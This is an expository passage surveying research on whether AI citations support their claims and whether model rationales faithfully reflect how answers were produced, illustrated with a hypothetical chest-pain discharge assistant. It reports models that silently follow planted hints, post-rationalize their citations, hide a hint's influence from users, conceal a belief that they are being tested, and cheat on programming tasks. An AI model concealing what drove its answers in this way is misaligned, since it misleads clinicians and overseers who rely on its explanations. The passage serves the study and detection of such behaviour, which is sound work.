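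A reader has to check whether the sources say this. The laboratory result has to be within the normal range. Suppose section 4 of the guideline reads: "A normal troponin makes a heart attack unlikely in patients whose pain began at least three hours before the blood test." The time limit is there because troponin takes time to rise, and it makes the guideline's claim narrower than the assistant's.

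Whether the sources are sufficient depends on the patient. If the pain began one hour before the blood test, both sources are genuine but don't justify sending the patient home, and the doctor would want a second test. Chest pain also has dangerous causes other than a heart attack, so even a perfectly supported sentence might not justify the recommendation.

The answer to the last question differs for each part of the sentence. The assistant could only have learned this patient's troponin level from its input, so it probably did use the laboratory result. But it may have learned during training that a normal troponin makes a heart attack unlikely, and it might have written the same words without the guideline. Even if both parts of the sentence came from the cited sources, the recommendation might have been based on something else, such as the remark about anxiety.

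### Checking that the words are there

Models that write references from memory often get them wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked the model's orthopaedic citations against PubMed, a database of medical literature, and found 49.34% fully correct. The model did not necessarily invent the rest, because even a misspelt name counted as an error. But a correct citation may still point to an irrelevant article, so the study treats its figure as an upper bound on reliability. References are also easy to obtain. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical information. Four gave no references at first, but all nine did when the researchers asked for them.

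Statements are easier to trace when a system retrieves documents before writing, because the program can link to a document it fetched. It can also check that a quotation occurs in the source. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested such a check on automated job interviews. A language model wrote 216 answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. An AI evaluator judged each answer on three criteria, for a total of 648 assessments. In each assessment, it decided whether the answer contained positive evidence, negative evidence or too little of either, and gave a supporting excerpt. A deterministic program, which always returns the same result for the same text, then looked for the excerpt in the candidate's answer. A candidate advanced only with verified positive evidence on all three criteria, and was rejected if there was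 verified negative evidence on any of them. The system deferred every other case.

The check flagged six of the 648 assessments. Alsayed compared the recommendations with reference judgments and found that nine of 200 disagreed without the check and eight of 195 disagreed with it. In an earlier round of the same size, the check increased deferrals from 18 to 24 but left disagreements at 26. These counts are small, and a disagreement is not necessarily an error, because the reference judgments came mostly from the same family of models that had written the answers.

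The check achieved so little because an evaluator can quote an answer accurately and still read too much into it. Seven of the nine disagreements concerned answers that Alsayed had designed to lack the information needed for a judgment. Alsayed concludes that an authentic quotation can be irrelevant, ambiguous or insufficient. In the chest-pain case, the same program would accept the quotation "A normal troponin makes a heart attack unlikely", although the assistant had cut off the condition about three hours.

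### How often medical citations support the statement

Checking whether a source supports a statement requires judging meaning, and researchers now use language models to do this on a large scale. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SourceCheckup, and applies it to seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses lacked full support. The figure for responses is higher because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments confirmed the results.

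Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. The cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements that the researchers could check. Their classifier was stricter than human readers, and after correcting for this they estimate 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Overviews without any sources were most common for the riskiest questions, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky.

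These figures show that support is still patchy on the open web, but they do not show a trend since 2025 because the questions and the judges differed. A hospital assistant that draws on a few good guidelines has an easier task. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models under roughly those conditions. The models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

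Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most of the shortfall came from details in the claims that the quotations didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation mentioned the aspirin and not the twelfth week. Zhang and colleagues then searched the guideline sections that the model had read and found the missing evidence for most such claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. So the low figure mainly reflects badly chosen quotations, and relatively few claims had no basis in the guidelines. A clinician who sees only the quotation cannot tell whether it was badly chosen or the claim has no basis in the guidelines.

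A source can also support a statement that is wrong, because a guideline may be out of date, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A correct statement may also carry a poor citation. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between these scores and how well the sources supported the statements. Overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest. By contrast, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong relationship. Forty-six physicians rated the sources that a dermatology assistant cited for its answers to multiple-choice questions, and judged 60.6% of the sources supportive. The assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where a majority found at least one supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others.

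The difference probably comes from the tasks. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, while the overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which a citation can't reveal. The physicians had also answered each question before rating the sources, so their opinion of the answer may have influenced their ratings, although they were instructed to keep the two separate. Discharge advice is more like the overviews than the multiple-choice questions, because leaving out a warning can be as harmful as stating something false.

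### Correct citations and citations the model relied on

These measurements all compare a statement with a source, but none shows whether the model used the source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document was also among those retrieved and causally affected the statement. Suppose a model writes from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that supports this. The citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the fact from the page. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*.

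Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a version of Google's Gemini that gave no sources in its answers but had a double-check feature. A green highlight meant that a Google search had found similar content, but the link beside it did not necessarily lead to a source Gemini had used. Such a link may be good evidence for the statement without showing how the model arrived at it.

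When a model writes its citations along with the answer, an experiment can test whether it cites a document merely because the wording matches. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, pasted each phrase into a document the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

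Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. Some documents might attract a citation even without the pasted words, so they subtracted that rate:

effect of pasting = P(cited | words pasted in) − P(cited | no words pasted in)

The control is needed to interpret the results for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the words pasted in, but 100% of the time without them, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents that already had a citation. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was zero, and the pasted words did attract citations. On one set of questions, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) moved to the altered document. The effect ranged from 9.1% to 14.8% across three sets based on Wikipedia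 and was 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. These models misplaced citations about as often as the original, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

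Neither experiment used medical questions or the models that hospitals now buy, so the percentages will not transfer. The percentages also don't measure how many citations are unfaithful overall. A citation that doesn't change may still have been added after the model had reached its answer, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that pasting in words might change how the model reaches that answer. The experiments do establish that a model can cite a document because the wording matches. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this may also happen in Google's overviews and be one reason why support and accuracy were unrelated, but their data cannot separate it from other explanations, such as poor sources. To test the chest-pain assistant, an engineer could change the troponin in the cited result to an abnormal value and see whether the advice changes.

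### What a link saves the reader

A source link makes a statement easier to check. If the clinician doubts that the troponin is normal, she can open the result directly instead of searching the chart. With a good quotation, she doesn't need to open anything. Zhang and colleagues favour quotations over links to whole documents for this reason, although they measured the quality of the quotations, not the time clinicians saved. A source is useful for checking even if the assistant didn't use it to produce the statement, because the laboratory result still shows what the troponin was. Links also let a hospital check statements in bulk, as the researchers did, and find out how often its assistant cites sources that don't support its statements.

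The saving can disappear if the links are poor. Peng and Feng distinguish traceability that exists on paper from traceability that people can use, and a busy reader can make little use of a link to a paywalled article or a long guideline. The overviews that cited sources had 8.5 on average, and few people would read that many. Peng and Feng also suggest that when checking is laborious, people may stop looking once they see a citation. Something similar may have happened in the dermatology study. When the physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only eight of 23 if one did. Chanda and colleagues caution that these groups are small and that they did not assign the sources at random.

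Links also cover only what the assistant wrote. The clinician could follow the links for all three reasons and find each correct, but none would lead her to the nurse's remark, because the assistant did not mention it.

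## Faithfulness: whether a rationale describes what produced the answer

The clinician can learn from a rationale whether the nurse's remark affected the advice only if the rationale is faithful, not just plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two properties because many papers had confused them. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but does not describe how the program reached its prediction, because the judge's belief in it has legal consequences.

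Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When a cardiologist reads the three reasons and agrees with them, she has only measured how plausible they are. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the program works.

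A correct answer does not show that the stated reasons are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness scores and correctness across several models and question sets. But the final step, from the written reasoning to the answer, tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer.

Researchers often treat a model's written steps as an account of what it computed. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The method or the safety argument relied on this assumption in 21.7% of all the papers and in 14 of the 35 medical papers.

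### Four conditions for a faithful rationale

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance*: each stated step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, which is not a cover for some other factor.
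- *Completeness*: the rationale discloses every factor that was critical to the conclusion. It need not describe every internal operation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The first two conditions overlap, but relevance applies to each step and dependence to the reasoning as a whole. The table below applies the conditions to the chest-pain rationale. The clinician sees the same three reasons in every row.

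| What produced the advice | Relevant | Dependent | Complete | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three findings and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ECG and the troponin, while the risk score made no difference | Not the risk score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The three findings together with the nurse's remark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The remark alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| The three findings, but the pain began only an hour before the blood test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

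The rationale in the last row accurately describes reasoning that is bad because the blood test came too early. It is still useful, because a clinician who knows when the pain began can spot the mistake. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about such cases. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first position is better, because if faithfulness required soundness, no account of a reasoning error could be faithful.

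### Why the text and the computation diverge

A language model carries out many operations in parallel for each token it writes, whereas prose presents one step at a time. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3. Different parts of the model may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorised fact, find it in the multiplication table for 8 and calculate it. A sentence about long division could describe at most one of these routes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 was also partial, because it left out the lookup. Barez and colleagues class such an account as incomplete but not false. This seems generous, because the measurements they cite show that the model did some calculation but do not show that it carried digits in the way it described.

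Parallel routes can also be redundant. In an experiment by Lanham and colleagues, a model wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. The researchers deleted that step, and the model still answered 12. It may have memorised the answer, or another route may have taken over when the first failed, which researchers call the Hydra effect.

Sometimes a model's answer is in effect fixed before it writes any reasons. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and the final result as 4. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

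A model can also write a wrong step and still reach the right answer. It may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13. A careful reader can catch this mismatch from the text alone, but could not detect the cosine that way.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel and redundant routes comes from small models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic design is the same. Training can also widen the mismatch. If developers penalise a model whenever a reader objects to its rationale, the model may learn to write rationales that reveal less.

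### The hint test

If reading cannot settle whether a rationale is faithful, someone has to run an experiment. A *hint test* adds a cue that shifts the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows a procedure with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
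3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to that option.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

An engineer could take cases where the chest-pain assistant recommended observation, add the line "The consultant thinks this patient can go home", and look at those where the advice changes to discharge.

If the rationale in such a case mentions the consultant, the engineer can conclude that the assistant reported this cue this time, but not that it reports every cue or that its other stated reasons affected the advice. If the rationale leaves out the consultant, she knows that it is incomplete, because it omits a factor that changed the advice. The reasons it does give may still have affected the advice, since the assistant could have weighed them along with the consultant's opinion. If the advice never changes, she learns nothing about the rationale from the test.

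Step 3 also requires care because an assistant that answers partly at random will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. The test would then count not mentioning the hint as a failure. Young reduced this problem by setting the models' randomness to zero. An engineer who can't do that has to run each version many times.

### What hint tests have found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

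Young's results from early 2026 are better. The study tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had little to do with model size.

The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of cases when it claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it gave a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it gave an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often an assistant would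 acknowledge a nurse's passing remark, because such a remark is neither an instruction nor an obvious breach of the rules.

An acknowledgment rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that changed its answer, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the lowest rate. But hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer 1,308 times, compared with 612 times for Seed-1.6-Flash. Young's counts imply about 415 silent (unacknowledged) changes for Qwen3.5-27B and 369 for Seed-1.6-Flash, out of 2,490 hinted questions each. A hospital choosing between two assistants should care more about silent changes, and Seed-1.6-Flash does slightly better on that measure.

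All these rates concern the chain of thought, which clinicians mostly do not see. Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hint, which appeared on average in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler possible reason is that the instructions asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room for explanation. Either way, a user who saw only the answers would usually have seen no mention of the hint.

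### The ablation test

A hint test looks for something the rationale omitted. To check a reason the rationale does state, an *ablation test* removes that reason or the input behind it to see whether the answer changes. To test the first reason in the chest-pain case, the engineer runs the logged case twenty times with the ECG finding and twenty times without it.

If the advice changes, the ECG finding made a difference in this case, but perhaps not in the way the rationale suggests. The assistant might have treated a recorded ECG as a sign that a doctor had already examined the patient. The engineer could check this by replacing the normal ECG with an abnormal one, which keeps the record complete but reverses the finding. This test differs from deleting the finding, because an abnormal ECG is a reason to keep the patient, while a missing one may only prompt the assistant to ask for an ECG.

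Researchers also run ablation tests on the chain of thought itself, as Lanham and colleagues did with the square root. They delete or alter a step, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether it reaches the same answer. This comes closer to testing the rationale because it leaves the input unchanged. But Barez and colleagues warn that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change only because the text is unusual.

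When the advice does not change, the obvious conclusion is that the reason was idle. That conclusion is often wrong.

### When each reason is enough alone

*Overdetermination* occurs when several factors are each enough for the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. Suppose the assistant recommends discharge whenever the record contains a normal ECG or a normal troponin, and ignores the risk score. (This would be poor medicine, but it keeps the example simple.) The engineer tries every combination, with twenty runs each:

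| Removed from the input | Runs that recommend discharge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| ECG | 20 |
| Troponin | 20 |
| Risk score | 20 |
| ECG and risk score | 20 |
| Troponin and risk score | 20 |
| ECG and troponin | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

If she had removed one finding at a time, she would have stopped after the fourth row and concluded that none of the three reasons had any effect on the advice. Removing findings together shows that the ECG and the troponin both mattered, because either one is enough to support the advice and it changes only when both are gone. She would have been right about the risk score, which makes no difference in any combination.

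Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase parts of the input usually assume each part contributes independently of the others. That assumption fails in the table, where the effect of removing the ECG depends entirely on whether the troponin is still there.

The number of runs needed to try every combination grows quickly. Three findings require eight versions of the case and 160 runs, while ten require 1,024 versions and 20,480 runs. Treating the stated reasons as a group takes fewer runs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind, which researchers developed for methods that highlight parts of a text. One removes all the parts highlighted as important and measures how much the output changes. The other keeps only those parts.

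In the chest-pain case, the two measures can reveal a factor that the engineer would otherwise miss. Suppose the assistant still recommends discharge when she removes only the three findings, and also when she removes only the nurse's remark. Then the findings are enough to produce that advice, and so is something else in the record. If the advice changes when she removes both the findings and the remark, the other factor is the remark. Had she tested only the remark, she would have seen no change and judged it harmless. It made no difference to this patient's advice, but it could lead the assistant to discharge another anxious patient whose tests are not normal.

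Redundant routes inside the model create the same problem for tests on the chain of thought. When the model still answered 12 without its written step, the step may have played no part in producing the answer, or it may have been one of two routes that were each sufficient. Deleting one step at a time cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Whether silence about a hint shows unfaithfulness

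Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when a rationale doesn't mention a hint, it may only be incomplete, though researchers have been calling it unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything in a computation spread across a large network. Zaman and Srivastava ran hint tests on three small models and reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of the chains of thought failing. Then they ran other tests on the failures.

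One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer. Another test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single written step, then checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed one of these two tests. The two tests also often disagreed. Gemma-3-4b-it did better on the first, and Llama-3.2-3B generally did better on the second.

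Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. They reasoned that if chains left out the hint because of compression, more attempts should produce one that mentions it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in formatting or in data tags, extra attempts hardly raised the chance.

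The 90% figure needs care, because repeated attempts raise the chance of any event that is not impossible. If a model mentioned the hint in 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

Zaman and Srivastava recognise the concern that they are picking out lucky attempts. They reply that luck would have produced similar growth for all the hints. This is a fair argument that kinds of hint really differ, but it does not help a clinician, who reads one rationale rather than the best of 16.

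Their most interesting experiment separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let "old text" be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and "new text" the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. P is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint, old text) − P(no hint, old text)

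indirect effect = P(no hint, new text) − P(no hint, old text)

Suppose the hint is the nurse's remark and the hinted answer is discharge. Without the remark, the probability of discharge is 0.20. It rises to 0.35 if the engineer adds the remark but keeps the old text, and to 0.60 if she removes the remark but pastes in the new text. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so the remark affected the answer mostly through reasoning that never mentions it. Perhaps the new text emphasizes the normal findings and omits when the pain began.

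Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in all three small models when the hint was the professor's opinion, and in several tests of larger models. This is good evidence that such text can help produce the answer and isn't just added afterward. But it can still omit what a reader needs to know. In the example, the clinician would see only clinical findings, with no sign that a remark about anxiety had shaped how the assistant presented them.

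The paper also reports a weakness in its method. The model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it often produced both false positives and false negatives. The findings held when the dots and unlearning tests were repeated on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. They differ on how much an omission matters. Under the four conditions, a rationale that leaves out a critical factor is unfaithful because it is incomplete, whereas Zaman and Srivastava call a rationale unfaithful only if it misdescribes the computation. In the chest-pain case, the clinician would want to know about the remark under either definition, so the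 label hardly matters.

### How the score depends on the judge

A hint test also needs a way to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. A search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to vote on the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, found acknowledgment in 69.7%.

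The methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the first method found acknowledgment, and in two cases only the second did. A phrase search checks only whether the text mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the text relies on the professor to reach its answer. A model might mention the hint but deny its influence, for example by writing "the professor suggests C, but let me work it out" and then reaching C through its own argument.

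The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search with the panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Published scores for DeepSeek-R1 include 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, from studies that differed in their hints, their judges and possibly the version of the model. Young concludes that scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same classifier, and recommends reporting a range.

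*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness, not just hint tests, is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, since someone can always find a counterexample. A supplier that advertises "90% faithful rationales" should therefore have to specify which cues it added, to which cases, and what it counted as an acknowledgment.

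### When the model needs its written steps

Some researchers expect rationales to be more reliable on hard problems. If a model cannot reach the answer without intermediate steps, those steps help produce the answer, and a reader who follows them sees part of the actual computation. Similarly, few people can multiply two five-digit numbers without writing anything down, and the numbers they write are part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues discuss this argument and cite work in which written reasoning revealed that models were cheating on programming tasks, where the cheating took some planning.

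This is the best argument for reading chains of thought, but it has two limits. First, producing extra text before answering may help a model more than what the text says. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers let them produce meaningless filler, such as dots. Models trained on corrupted reasoning sometimes did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. A written step can therefore help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, as in the program that adds 10 to every number it writes.

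Second, a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and notes OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient with three normal findings is probably an easy case for such models, so the argument from necessity offers little support for the chest-pain rationale. It might offer more support if the patient had six interacting illnesses and took a dozen drugs.

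### Reading the model's internal activity

Models may write down less of what they compute, so researchers also try to read the computation directly. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards close reconstruction, which pushes the first copy to include useful information in its description.

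Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output. The tool's descriptions are also rationales written by a model, so they need testing too. Its training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers confirmed the cases by independent methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that noise from some parts of the data corrupted its readings, and present a version that filters out much of this noise. An engineer might use the lens to find that the concept of anxiety was active while the assistant worked on the chest-pain case. That would show that the assistant had registered the remark, but not that the remark affected the advice.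 To find that out, she would have to suppress the concept inside the model and see whether the advice changed. This is another ablation test and has the same problem with overdetermination. Barez and colleagues add that such interventions can have side effects on other parts of the computation, and that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

The leading research teams have lowered their ambitions accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, describes a shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand how models work. Anthropic now uses monitors in its products that track models' internal activity, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

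A hospital that rents its assistant usually has no access to the model's activations, so it would depend on the supplier for any check that uses them. The hospital can run hint and ablation tests itself, because these require only the logged input, the same model version and enough repeated runs.

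## How medical rationales fare when tested

Researchers have begun to run hint and ablation tests on medical questions. Nearly all of these tests use exam questions with one right answer. The results look bad for written rationales, though some are less damaging than they appear.

### Right answers with flawed reasons

An earlier approach was to have doctors check whether a model's stated reasons were correct. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, using 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 81.6% of them correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up.

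The physicians found a flaw in the rationale for 35.5% of the model's correct answers. Most of these flaws concerned the image. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

These physicians judged whether the rationales were sound, not whether they were faithful. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that a correct answer comes with a sound rationale.

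Newer models may have closed much of this gap. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' diagnoses and written reasoning on hospital cases, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 across 3,033 case-model pairs. But a model that has the right diagnosis can easily write the standard reasons for it, however it reached that diagnosis, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the correlation rules out superficial pattern matching.

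### Redacting the evidence for each reason

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness directly. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave up to five reasons per answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed after only 10% of these removals for ChatGPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude.

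One of the researchers' examples shows why the figure could be so low. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model still had that information, since the next sentence of the question mentioned that the boy had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

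Afolabi and colleagues also compared two rates. A removal turned 5–11% of the right answers wrong, but it turned 14–31% of the wrong answers right. They conclude that removing the stated reasons helped more often than it hurt, which suggests that the reasons were often unfaithful. But the models had far more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. Multiplying each rate by the number of answers it applies to gives the average effect of one removal on 100 questions:

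| Model | Right at first | Turned wrong | Wrong at first | Turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 4.6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 9.5 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 8.0 | 11 | 2.4 |

Removals therefore did more harm than good for all three models.

Chance could also explain why the second rate is higher. Suppose a model gets a question right in 80% of runs and picks the same wrong option in the other 20%. Asking it the unaltered question again will turn a right first answer wrong 20% of the time and a wrong first answer right 80% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues used the models' default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run, so some of the changes they counted may have had nothing to do with the redaction. They acknowledge that the redaction marks may have affected the answers, and call the result likely evidence of unfaithfulness but not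 proof.

### Answer positions and hints

In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues put three solved examples before each question, all with the correct answer at option B. This pattern had misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023, but it hardly affected the newer models, which wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases when the right answer was elsewhere. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but that omission is harmless if the pattern had no influence.

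The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the prompt and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 gave the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87% to 13%.

A phrase search found no acknowledgment of the hint in any answer from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini. Claude acknowledged 51 of the 100 wrong hints and none of the correct ones. It gave the wrong hinted answer about as often when it acknowledged the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it did not (39 of 49).

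The models may have treated a line that presented an answer as correct as a request to argue for it, so these rates are a poor guide to the effect of a nurse's passing remark. The missing acknowledgments are more worrying, because a doctor who read one of these rationales would have found a short medical argument for a wrong answer, with no sign of where the answer came from. The phrase search may have missed subtle acknowledgments, and it covered only the short explanations the researchers had requested, not any hidden chain of thought.

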